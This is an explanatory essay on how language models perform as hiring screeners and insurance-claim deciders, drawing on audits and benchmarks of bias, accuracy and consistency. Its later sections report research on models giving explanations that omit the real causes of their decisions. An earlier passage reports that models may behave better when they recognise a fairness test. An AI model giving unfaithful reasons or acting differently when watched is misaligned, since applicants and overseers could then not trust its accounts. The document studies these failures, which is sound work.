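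If a recruiter then reads the 180 accepted files, they will catch most of the 90 wrongful acceptances but none of the ten wrongful refusals, because the employer never sees those applicants. A recruiter checking rejected files at random would have to read about 82 to find one qualified person. The ten qualified applicants get the same email as everyone else who was rejected, so they have no particular reason to complain.

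The employer therefore sees only part of how well the system works. Suppose the employer wants to interview fewer unqualified people and raises the cutoff, so that only 5% of them get through, along with 80% of the qualified. The recruiter now receives 125 applications, 80 of them from qualified people. To the employer, the software seems to have improved, because the qualified share has risen from 50% to 64%. But the number of qualified people wrongly rejected has doubled, from ten to 20.

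The screener still compares well with a recruiter who reads only the first 200 applications. If people apply in no particular order, that recruiter misses about 80 of the 100 qualified applicants, while the screener wrongly refuses ten. Whether ten wrongful refusals is a bad result depends on what the employer would otherwise have done.

A model's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it treats men and women equally, so an employer has to measure discrimination separately. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are qualified for a job, and a model rejects ten of them. If it rejects five men and five women, it passes 90% of each group. If it rejects two men and eight women, it passes 96% of the men and 84% of the women, but its overall accuracy is the same.

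### Callback gaps in language models

Gao and colleagues measured it with a paired-résumé audit. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and made four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The instructions told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview for one applicant at a time. The callback gap here is the White-named applicants' rate minus the Black-named applicants' rate, so a positive number favours White-coded names and a negative one Black-coded names. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, which gives

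(953 − 443) / 24,024 × 100 = 2.12 percentage points

Kline and colleagues found about the same gap among large employers. Gao and colleagues also tested 13 of the 14 models for a gender gap, calculated as men minus women. Here are the results for six of those models. An asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

| Model | Applicants advanced in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
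|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favoured Black-coded names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast, are not statistically significant under a stricter test. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women and two showed no gap.

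Gao and colleagues suggest that AI companies, in training their models not to discriminate, first overcorrected and then came closer to neutral. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. A preference for Black or female applicants is also unfair, as they point out, because the rejected White or male applicant was just as good.

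Across all 14 models, the share of applicants advanced in the race test (second column) ran from 13% to 91%, so an applicant's chances depended far more on which model the employer had picked than on the applicant's name. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, which used much the same profiles. The difference is hard to explain, and Gao and colleagues don't discuss it.

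The set-up was simpler than most real hiring. The models gave one-word answers, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering. All the jobs were entry-level, so the results may not apply to hiring a surgeon or a finance director.

### Why other audits find something else

Other audits conflict with this one and with each other. Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that men whose résumés suggested a Chinese or Caucasian background did better than women whose résumés suggested a Malay or Indian one. The results conflict for several reasons, not all of which involve mistakes.

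The direction of a model's gender bias can depend on what it is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from the period of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about hiring, qualifications and pay, using the same résumés. On average, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and they tended to rate women as better qualified. But most of them offered women less pay. An audit of only hiring or only pay would therefore have missed a bias in the other direction. The results also cast doubt on the idea that models of that generation generally favoured men, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in the test by Gao and colleagues.

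The size of a callback gap also depends on how many close decisions the researchers include, because a name can only change a close decision. Castleman and colleagues found that when one applicant was better qualified, the models' mistakes affected all groups about equally. When two applicants were equally good and the model had to choose, most models picked White men least often, although GPT-5 chose almost evenly among the groups.

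That may help explain why realistic instructions can bring out a bias that a bare test misses. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added details an employer would give, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by race and gender by up to 12%, in leading commercial models as well as open ones. The top 10% instruction forces a model to choose among good candidates, so more decisions are close enough for a name to tip. The text about company culture might work differently, perhaps by suggesting what kind of person fits in. A vendor's test that finds no bias with a bare prompt therefore doesn't show that the model will be unbiased once an employer adds such details.

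The test itself can also produce differences that look like discrimination. A study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) examined whether this happens in other fields. The researchers gave 12 résumés 40 names each and asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate the applicants from 1 to 5, give a yes-or-no answer on each, and rank them in groups of four. They did the same with loan applications and emergency patients.

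The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups, and none showed a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% standard, that many comparisons would be expected to produce one or two false alarms (36 × 0.05 = 1.8), so the researchers applied a stricter standard to all of them together. For hiring, the difference in yes-or-no decisions between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

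An applicant's position on the list also affected the ranking. Applicants listed first gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, roughly twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the estimates are too uncertain to be sure which effect is larger. Roy and colleagues, using other models and instructions, found that being listed last was better, so employers have no general rule for correcting for position.

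Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in one of their own side tests, which used reworded instructions. The software that assigned names to résumés had given the Black names weaker résumés on average, which made Black applicants seem to score 0.32 points lower on the five-point scale. When the researchers compared applicants with similar résumés, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

Models may also behave well because they can tell they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had sent them earlier and asked what the requests had been for. When a request had listed four identical applications under different names, 89% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. The figure was the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the identical text, rather than the names, may have revealed the test. The models also declared a tie in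 every one of these identical sets, which makes this kind of side-by-side test nearly useless. The problem applies less to the study by Gao and colleagues, who showed one applicant at a time. When Vohra and Ravikiran did that, no model volunteered that it was a fairness test.

Despite their different headline findings, the two studies got similar results for Qwen3.5-397B, which both tested. Gao and colleagues found a gap of about one point in favour of Black-coded names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings, the gap was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. A test with 6,006 advertisements can detect a small preference more reliably than one with 12 résumés. It seems fair to conclude that name effects in recent models are usually small in simple tests, that they more often favour Black and female applicants than disadvantage them, and that neither pattern is reliable once an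 employer changes the instructions.

### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

Telling a model not to discriminate often fails. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese corporate setting and found that they scored women higher than men, though one might expect the reverse there. Telling the models to disregard gender didn't reduce the difference in any of them. Gerszberg and colleagues added a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion to their prompts, with no consistent benefit. Anti-bias instructions also failed in the experiment with company details, even though earlier studies had found that they worked in simpler tests.

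In Singapore, asking the model to explain its decisions didn't reliably reduce the bias either, and with some models it may have increased it. Gerszberg and colleagues found that when the prompt asked for reasons, models hired fewer people from every group, by 15% to 40% depending on the other instructions. An employer that asks for reasons to make the process more open may therefore end up rejecting more applicants.

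Removing the name works better, but only if the name is what reveals the applicant's gender or ethnicity. In the Japanese study, it eliminated nearly all of the advantage for women. The résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact* were already anonymous, and the models still inferred ethnicity from the languages applicants spoke and gender from their hobbies and activities. An employer could remove those details too, but a hospital in Singapore may have a good reason to want a nurse who speaks Malay.

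A more technical remedy is to change what happens inside the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it works, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to race or gender. The researchers who added company details to their prompts found these patterns and neutralised them while the model was running. The differences in interview rates fell to under 1% in most cases and never exceeded 2.5%, with little loss in the model's other abilities. This method requires access to the model's internal workings, so employers that rent a commercial model would usually need the vendor to do it.

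### Fair on average, arbitrary for the applicant

Names may affect individual decisions even when the callback gap is zero. In the race test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b chose one of two identically qualified applicants for an interview and rejected the other in 2,803 pairs, or about 12% of the total. It favoured the White-named applicant in 1,382 of these pairs and the Black-named applicant in 1,421, so the differences nearly cancelled out and the gap was 0.16 points. A regulator who looked only at the averages would miss these differences.

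Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied this problem in a common setup where one model summarises a résumé and another judges the summary. They used four older models, most of them small, to generate nearly a million summaries. Each résumé had eight versions, with names that suggested different races and sexes. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. The facts hardly changed with the name, and the assessment usually didn't either, but occasionally the assessment changed a lot.

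Two models then scored the applicants out of 10. To measure how often the name mattered, the researchers set a pass mark and counted how many of the eight versions reached it. If *k* versions pass, the share of possible pairs that get different results is

*k*(8 − *k*) / 28

where 28 is the number of ways to pick two versions out of eight. If six pass and two fail, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs disagree, or 43%. With a pass mark of 6, when the judges read the résumés themselves, on average 5.6% of pairs disagreed for one judge and 2.9% for the other. When they read only the sentence of assessment, this rose to 8.8% and 10.2%. At the same time, the average differences between racial groups, which had been visible in the scores for full résumés, almost vanished. The process had become fairer by the usual measure and more arbitrary for each applicant. When the judges read all four sentences,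 the figure was 4.4% for both, so the extra instability came mainly from relying on the assessment alone.

Much of this variation comes from instability in the model's assessments rather than from the names. Nghiem and colleagues also ran the same résumé twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly changed the assessment, the assessment was also unstable when the name stayed the same. Those applicants were so close to the cutoff, or so hard for the model to assess, that almost any disturbance could change the result.

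Roy and colleagues found no overall difference between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames, but some individual scores differed widely. For one software job, GPT-OSS-120B scored both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 85. After the researchers removed two requirements, it scored Nadar at 55 and Duraisamy at 78. They picked out this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't prove that the surname caused the difference. It does show that essentially the same résumé can get scores 23 points apart, enough for only Duraisamy to get an interview if the cutoff were 70.

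One inexpensive safeguard would be to run every application two or three times and send those with conflicting results to a recruiter, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race or sex. This wouldn't catch errors that the model repeats on every run. Under direct control, where no recruiter reviews the results, the employer would need another rule for conflicting cases, such as advancing anyone who passes at least once.

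### Résumés written by a model

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, which creates a kind of favouritism with no equivalent in the older audits. Earlier research had found that models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether this affects hiring, using 2,245 résumés people wrote before generative AI became widespread. It reports evidence that a model screening résumés can favour those it generated over equivalent ones written by people or by other models.

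An applicant who wrote their résumé with the same model the employer uses could therefore beat an equally good applicant who wrote their own or used a competing product. Applicants usually can't find out which model the employer uses, so for most of them a match would be luck. Those who know about the effect could write several versions with different models, hoping one matches. This favors applicants who are comfortable with these tools, which may be reasonable when hiring for a marketing job but not for a care home.

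The usual tests would miss a screener's preference for text its own model wrote. A paired-résumé audit changes only the name, so any preference for the style applies equally to both applicants. The accuracy test by Castleman and colleagues would also miss it, because one model wrote both résumés in each pair. To check for this preference, an employer could take 50 old résumés, have several models rewrite each one without adding facts, and see whether the screener gives higher scores to the versions its own model wrote.

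## How often do models get insurance claims wrong, and who pays for the errors?

Researchers can test a language model more directly on insurance claims than on job applications, because a claim usually has a right answer. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a paper from Fudan University and Nanjing University in China, tested six models on 3,780 invented claims on car, property and health policies. The models decided correctly whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Four claims experts averaged 97% on the decisions for a sample of the same claims.

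### One claim, from the file to the payment

The team gives a simplified example of how to work out the right answer. A customer with medical insurance has an accident and claims 24,000 yuan for hospital bills.

The claim must first be eligible, which means that the policy is in force, the accident fell within the insured period, and the customer, when buying the policy, did not hide anything that would bar the claim. This customer meets all three conditions.

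Next come the event and its cause. The bills have to relate to a covered medical event, and the costs have to be reasonable and necessary. The policy also has a waiting period after it starts, and the accident happened during it. That would normally end the claim, but this policy makes an exception for accidents. A claim passes this stage if it meets the condition

covered event AND reasonable costs AND (outside the waiting period OR an accident OR a waiver)

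Then the insurer checks that the hospital and the type of expense qualify for coverage and that no exclusion applies. An exclusion blocks payment only if the facts fit it, those facts have the required connection to the loss, the exclusion is legally valid, and no exception restores coverage. In the example, one exclusion meets the first three conditions, but an exception restores coverage.

The rest is arithmetic. Of the 24,000 yuan, 2,000 is for things the policy doesn't cover, and other compensation has already taken care of 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and everything above that:

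0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan

If the insurer has already advanced 1,000 yuan, it now owes 6,000. A model that failed to apply the accident exception would reject the whole claim, while one that left out the other compensation would pay 17,000.

### How the six models did

Claims experts and language models wrote the rules from policies, insurance law and the experts' own knowledge. GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote the claim files, and fixed formulas like the ones above produced the right answers. Since GPT-5.6-Sol also took the test, it might have had an advantage on files it had written. To check, the researchers had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the files instead, and no model's accuracy on any type of insurance changed by more than 1.1 percentage points.

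| Model | Decision right | Decision right, medical claims only | Decision and amount right | Every rule right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 80.05% | 73.51% | 69.72% | 36.90% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 79.29% | 70.22% | 73.15% | 31.96% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.46% | 71.79% | 69.21% | 26.51% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76.64% | 71.79% | 64.88% | 26.43% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.19% | 69.91% | 64.26% | 14.68% |
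| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.23% | 65.05% | 47.54% | 15.03% |

Every model did worst on medical claims. Kimi-K2.6 made the right decision on 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical claims, so an insurer that tested it only on car claims would learn little about its accuracy on medical ones.

The standard for amounts was so strict that an answer of 7,002 on the 7,000-yuan claim above would count as wrong. Some of the failures may therefore be trivial, but others were not. On valid claims that the models approved, GPT-5.6-Sol's amounts were off by an average of 6% and Qwen3.5-27B's by 29%.

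The human experts reviewed about a tenth of the case families without seeing the answers. They averaged 96.79% on decisions and 96.32% on amounts, far better than any of the models. The comparison isn't quite even, because the experts had the individual rules and the calculation rules, while the models had only the claim file when they decided whether to pay. The experts may also have had more time than an adjuster with a full caseload, since they received the equivalent of 35 days' pay for the work.

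### How small errors add up

GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of individual rules correctly, which sounds good enough for most purposes. But a case in the test has about 23 rules on average (86,656 judgments divided by 3,780 cases). If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of getting all of them right is

0.9548²³ ≈ 0.35

The model actually managed it in 36.90% of cases, which was the best result of the six.

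Errors aren't always independent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged 87.13% of rules correctly, which would leave about 4% of cases free of errors if the errors were spread at random. It got every rule right in 26.51% of cases because its errors were concentrated in fewer of them. Kimi-K2.6 judged more rules correctly, at 89.31%, but its errors were spread across more cases, and only 14.68% were error-free. An insurer might prefer concentrated errors, provided it can tell which cases contain them.

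The human results include a figure that is hard to believe. The experts reportedly judged 93.99% of rules correctly and got every rule right in 92.46% of cases. With independent errors, the first number would leave only about 24% of cases free of mistakes. For both to be true, all the experts' errors would have to fall in the remaining 7.54% of cases. If those cases had a typical number of rules, the experts would have misjudged most of them:

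6.01 / 7.54 ≈ 80%

Trained claims staff are unlikely to get four out of five rules wrong in a file, when tossing a coin would get half of them right. The researchers may have calculated the second figure in some other way, or it may be a mistake, so the 92% for humans shouldn't be compared with the 37% for the best model. The 97% for payment decisions doesn't have this problem.

### Right payments for the wrong reasons

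Most of the models' mistakes on individual rules didn't change the outcome. Suppose a model misreads the policy in the example as waiving the waiting period. The accident exception already allows the claim, so the customer still gets 7,000 yuan. Depending on the model, 48% to 67% of cases had at least one misjudged rule but a correct payment decision. In another 2% to 5%, the model judged every rule correctly but made the wrong decision.

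This is partly because the researchers asked about each rule, each stage and the final decision in separate requests, so a correct decision didn't necessarily rest on the faulty judgments. Still, the results show that a model's answers about the same claim are often inconsistent. GPT-5.6-Sol made the right payment decision 86% of the time when it had judged every rule in a case correctly, compared with 76% when it had misjudged at least one. An insurer might do better to ask the model only the small questions and let ordinary code combine the answers, but the researchers don't report testing this.

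All six models were least accurate when assessing the event and its cause, scoring between 70% and 76%. Mistakes at this stage were the most common, but usually not the most serious. For GPT-5.6-Sol, 42% of the cases with a mistake at this stage also had a wrong final decision, compared with 63% for eligibility and 59% for coverage and exclusions. In property claims, the same model misjudged whether an expense fell under an exclusion in 44% of the cases where the question arose.

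A faulty step that doesn't affect the outcome of one claim can change the outcome of another. To test this, the researchers changed selected facts in claim files and left the rest alone, producing 3,405 pairs of claims. A variant of the medical example might replace the accident with an illness, so that the waiting period would now rule out the claim. When the right answer for a stage changed and the model had judged the original correctly, it got the new version wrong in 29% to 40% of cases. The model processed each file separately, so it wasn't repeating an earlier answer.

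The models made similar errors with payment amounts. Even when a model got the original payment right and judged all the changed rules correctly, it gave the wrong amount for the altered claim in 9% to 19% of pairs. This matters because real claims change as new documents arrive, such as a second invoice or a corrected date of admission.

### Missing facts and unfinished work

The largest gap in these results is that the published tables don't separate wrongful refusals from wrongful acceptances. A model that errs on 20% of claims might be refusing valid claims, paying invalid ones, or both, and an insurer would need to know which before letting the model decide anything.

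The files were also synthetic and tidy, whereas real ones have missing pages and contradictory statements. The six models didn't include the strongest ones available in October 2026, so an insurer that paid more could probably get better results. Specialised models might help too. *Design, Results and Industry Implications of the World's First Insurance Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), from China's Central University of Finance and Economics, found that models built for insurance suited the work better than general-purpose ones, although decision reasoning was still among the main weaknesses. InsLogicBench, which Liu and colleagues presented at the 2026 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tests the step from policy clauses and facts to a verdict, but doesn't follow the claim through to a payment in the same way.

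Evidence from real claims is much more limited. For instance, Mo and colleagues reported 80% for their warranty system, but that figure only measured agreement with past records.

A test of cancer-drug coverage shows which way models err when a file is incomplete. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, used the rules of South Korea's national health insurance for 74 drug treatments. For each treatment, they wrote one case that met the rules, one that broke them and one that lacked a necessary fact. For example, the insurance covers topotecan as a second-line treatment for cervical cancer that has come back. If the file doesn't say which line of treatment it is, the right answer is that there isn't enough information to decide.

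Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, correctly identified 93% to 99% of the eligible cases and 86% to 97% of the ineligible ones, but only 45% to 70% of the cases with missing facts. They classified 28% to 50% of those incomplete cases as eligible and no more than 5% as ineligible, in effect treating the missing facts as if they supported the claim. The instructions had explicitly offered "undeterminable" as an answer, and telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

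That is good news for patients, up to a point, but it would worry an insurer that pays claims automatically. The results come from one country's rules for three kinds of cancer, and a third of the cases deliberately left out facts, so the proportions would differ elsewhere.

Reaching a decision is only part of an insurer's work. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated office software with a handbook of 1,290 documents. On the insurer's side, an agent had to take in a prior authorisation request, find the relevant policy, carry the case through reviews by a nurse and a doctor, and issue a decision. The best agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 41.3% of these tasks.

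One faulty step anywhere made the whole task a failure, so the 59% failure rate doesn't mean that the agent got 59% of the decisions wrong. Across the full test, which also included work for hospitals and care managers, 23% of the failures happened because the agent never took a required final action. The test had only 25 insurer tasks, and Chen and colleagues had no full set of human results to compare with.

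Their results on consistency are easier to interpret. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 48% of the insurer tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 12% on all three. A claimant's result could therefore depend on which attempt the insurer used. The agents also did much worse when given many cases at once. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all 25 cases in one session, its success rate fell from 32% to under 3%, because it opened many cases and finished few. An insurer could avoid this failure by starting a new session for each claim.

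### Who bears each kind of error

A wrongful refusal harms one person. Before treatment, it may leave the patient to go without care, pay for it themselves or wait for an appeal. After treatment, they may face a bill they had expected the insurer to pay. A wrongful acceptance costs the insurer money, which it can recover over time through everyone's premiums. For an insurer with 100,000 customers, wrongly refusing a 7,000-yuan claim leaves one family 7,000 yuan short, while wrongly paying it costs 0.07 yuan per customer.

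Many small losses still add up. If that insurer pays out 300 million yuan a year and 3% goes on invalid claims, those claims cost each customer 90 yuan a year. Approving a claim can also harm the patient if the treatment is an operation they don't need.

An insurer finds wrongly paid claims only by auditing, because nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received. It finds wrongly refused claims mainly when the affected person complains, and it keeps the money if they don't.

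Most people don't appeal when an insurer turns them down. Two reports from KFF, an American health policy research organisation, give the best recent figures. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans people buy themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov, and counts claims made after treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers the private plans that serve more than half of the people on Medicare, and counts requests made before treatment. Both reports include decisions by people and by all kinds of software, so they describe the system that language models are entering rather than the models' own performance.

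| 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans, claims after treatment | Medicare Advantage, requests before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 451 million (in-network) | 52.8 million |
| Denied | 19% | 7.7%, in full or in part |
| Denials appealed | about 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Appeals that succeeded | about a third | 80.7%, in full or in part |

For HealthCare.gov plans, KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed. Its raw counts, 165,863 of 262,982, give 63%, perhaps because the government withholds very small numbers from the data. The difference hardly matters, since people appealed only about three in every 1,000 denials.

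The 80.7% success rate for Medicare Advantage appeals can't be taken as the share of all denials that were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a missing document. The rate also ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene, two of the larger insurers, probably because insurers differ in how they handle requests as well as in how often they are wrong.

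Appeals overturned about 380,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, while about 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If only one in ten of the unchallenged denials was wrong, that would be about 360,000 more wrongful denials, nearly as many as were overturned. An insurer that judged its model by successful appeals could therefore miss about half of the wrongful denials.

Wrongful refusals may also go uncorrected more often for people with less money. According to *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that help patients obtain care, patients with household incomes under $50,000 are among the least likely to contest a denial. Many people don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

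### Letting a model approve but never deny

Wrongful refusals do more harm to the person affected than wrongful approvals, so an insurer could let a model approve claims on its own but not refuse them. Some health insurers say they already do this with prior authorisation, and some US states have passed laws intended to keep a person involved in denials.

The insurer would carry the cost of mistaken approvals, and it is the party best placed to measure and limit them. Whether it can afford them depends on the size of the claim. Automatic approval saves the insurer money as long as

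share of invalid claims among those approved × average payment < cost of having a person check one

assuming that the person would catch the invalid ones. Suppose that 1% of the approved claims are invalid, the average payment is $500 and a check costs $20. Paying without looking then loses $5 a claim and saves $20. For claims of $20,000 the same error rate loses $200 each, so a person should look at them. A cap on the amount that the model can approve follows directly from this.

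The share of invalid claims won't stay at 1% if people learn what the model accepts. A fraudster can submit small claims with different wording and see which ones get paid. If the invalid share rises to 5%, the insurer loses an average of $25 on each $500 claim and would have done better to keep its adjusters. It would notice only if it had adjusters check a random sample of the approved claims. The tendency Seo and colleagues found, to treat a missing fact as a satisfied condition, would make fraud worse, because leaving something out is easier than forging it. A conventional program could guard against that by holding back each file from the model until all the required fields and documents are present.

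There is little public evidence on how much approve-only systems lose to fraud, but a Medicare programme gives some idea of what checking can save. According to KFF, the government saved about $650 million over four years by requiring prior authorisation for regular, non-emergency ambulance journeys. That figure compares having a check with having none, and it includes unnecessary journeys as well as fraud. An approve-only model still checks claims, so it should lose less than a system with no checks, but how much less depends on how easily people can fool it.

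The rule must also define "approve" precisely. In Medicare Advantage, 27% of the denials in 2024 were partial, as when an insurer allows ten of 14 therapy sessions. If a model could approve the ten on its own, it would be refusing the other four. Paying too little is also a partial refusal, and the models in *InsClaimBench* often got the amount wrong even when they were right to pay. A customer who is owed 7,000 yuan but receives 5,000 has been wrongly refused 2,000, and may not notice. To protect people, the rule would have to let the model pay only the full amount claimed, minus any fixed deductions that ordinary code can calculate, and refer the claim to a person whenever the model would pay less.

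At the other extreme, requiring a person to make every denial could waste a lot of work. HealthCare.gov insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims in 2024. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about seven million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 3,500 people. The 157 insurers could afford that, though difficult medical cases would take much longer than five minutes. But only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while 25% were administrative, such as duplicate claims and missing information. Ordinary software can send back duplicates and ask for missing information before anyone denies the claim.

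The rule works best for small, routine claims with complete files, where the insurer can afford a mistake and check a sample afterwards. It works less well for expensive treatments, and badly for risky ones that the patient might not need. Barring the model from denying claims also does little for a patient who needs chemotherapy if the claim then waits weeks for an adjuster, so an insurer that adopts the rule needs a deadline for claims its model doesn't approve.

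## Can a model say why it refused someone?

Someone who is fired, or refused a job or an insurance claim, may want to know which rule the decision applied, which facts it relied on, and what caused it. Suppose a hospital rejects a nurse. The rule is that applicants need two years on a surgical ward, and the fact is that her résumé shows 18 months. But if the hospital would have interviewed a nurse with the same 18 months and a different surname, her surname was part of the cause, even though the rule is real and the fact is correct.

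She would use each answer differently. If she knows the rule, she can apply again in six months. If she knows the facts, she can point out that the software missed her first job. She needs the cause to find out whether the hospital discriminated against her.

A language model will readily give a rule, facts and a cause for a rejection, and its explanation is usually better written than a human resources department's. Anyone with the job description and the résumé can check the rule and the facts, but nobody can check the cause just by reading the explanation. An explanation is faithful if the reason it states actually produced the decision.

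A faithful explanation matters less for insurance claims, because a second adjuster can check a denial against the policy however the model reached it. For the same reason, a model that reaches the right payout by wrong steps may not harm that claimant. Hiring decisions can't be checked this way, because an employer can choose among qualified people for almost any reason except the few that the law forbids. In firing, an employer can give a reason that is true but isn't why it acted, as when a firm cites a worker's lateness but dismisses him because he complained about safety.

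### How researchers test a stated reason

Because a language model writes its answer in order, reasons that follow the verdict can't have contributed to it. Reasons that come first do influence the verdict, and *Small Changes, Big Impact* asked for two or three sentences of explanation before the decision. But the résumé is still part of the input, so a name on it can affect both the reasons and the verdict without appearing in either. The paper cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues in which models' step-by-step reasoning justified biased answers without revealing what had caused them.

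Asking a model for reasons only when an applicant complains is worse than asking when it makes the decision, though it might save the employer money. The request changes the model's instructions, and Gerszberg and colleagues found that asking for reasons changes how many people a model hires. The applicant would therefore get an explanation from a slightly different process than the one that rejected them.

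To test whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers change one fact in a file, as in a paired-résumé audit, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, they check whether the reasoning mentioned that fact. Suppose they run 1,000 applications under both a woman's name and a man's, and the decision changes in 70 of them. If 50 of those changes favour the woman and 20 favour the man, the woman's name raises the rate of favourable decisions by three percentage points. If the reasoning cites the applicant's sex in only seven of the 70, the model mentioned it in 10% of the cases where it changed the decision.

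The name made no difference to the other 930 applications, so the reason given to most rejected applicants may leave out nothing important. An applicant with only a rejection letter can't tell whether they are one of the 930 or one of the 70. Some of the 70 decisions might have changed even if the name had stayed the same, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same file. The employer would have to run both versions of an application many times to find out whether the name affected that applicant's result.

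### What the reasoning left out

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated this test and applied it to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. One language model looked at 30 sample applications for each task and proposed factors that might matter. Other models rewrote the applications to add or remove each factor and checked the deciding model's reasoning. A factor counted as unmentioned if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

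In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. When it rejected the application, the model treated the applicant's debts relative to income as decisive, but when it approved the other, it reasoned that good creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who saw only that one. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the answers where the decision had changed.

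For hiring, the researchers used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. The table shows the unmentioned effects they found, in percentage points. A range covers the results from several versions of the test, such as changing a first name or pronouns. A dash means the researchers found no clear effect or the model cited the factor too often for its effect to count as unmentioned.

| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black applicants |
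|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

These effects are in the same direction as the callback gaps that Gao and colleagues found in most recent models. The pattern is more convincing than any single effect, because about a third of the effects across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The hiring test also covered only software engineering, and the models date from 2025.

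A factor that a model leaves out of its explanation can still be a legitimate one. QwQ-32B accepted applicants whose résumés showed some Spanish four percentage points more often, although the job description didn't ask for any language. An employer might be happy with that preference but would want to know about it, and so would the applicants who lost out.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race and sex far more than the other models did. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its initial answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases, however, Grok often noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, which the test counts as a mention. A model could therefore pass by writing that it had ignored an applicant's race when race had changed its decision, which is worse for the applicant than not mentioning race at all.

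When Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model secret preferences to see whether the method would find them, it missed six out of 40. The method can also find only the factors that a person or a model has suggested testing. More elaborate reasoning may not help much. In loan decisions, QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned biases as a related model without its training in reasoning.

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of reading what it writes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a pattern in models' internal numbers that corresponds to expertise, and strengthening or weakening it changed how often the models hired. The signals that influenced hiring differed between demographic groups even when the decisions showed no difference. This hidden difference hasn't harmed an applicant if the decision would be the same whatever their group, but it might under other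 instructions, and the applicant wouldn't learn of it from a rejection letter.

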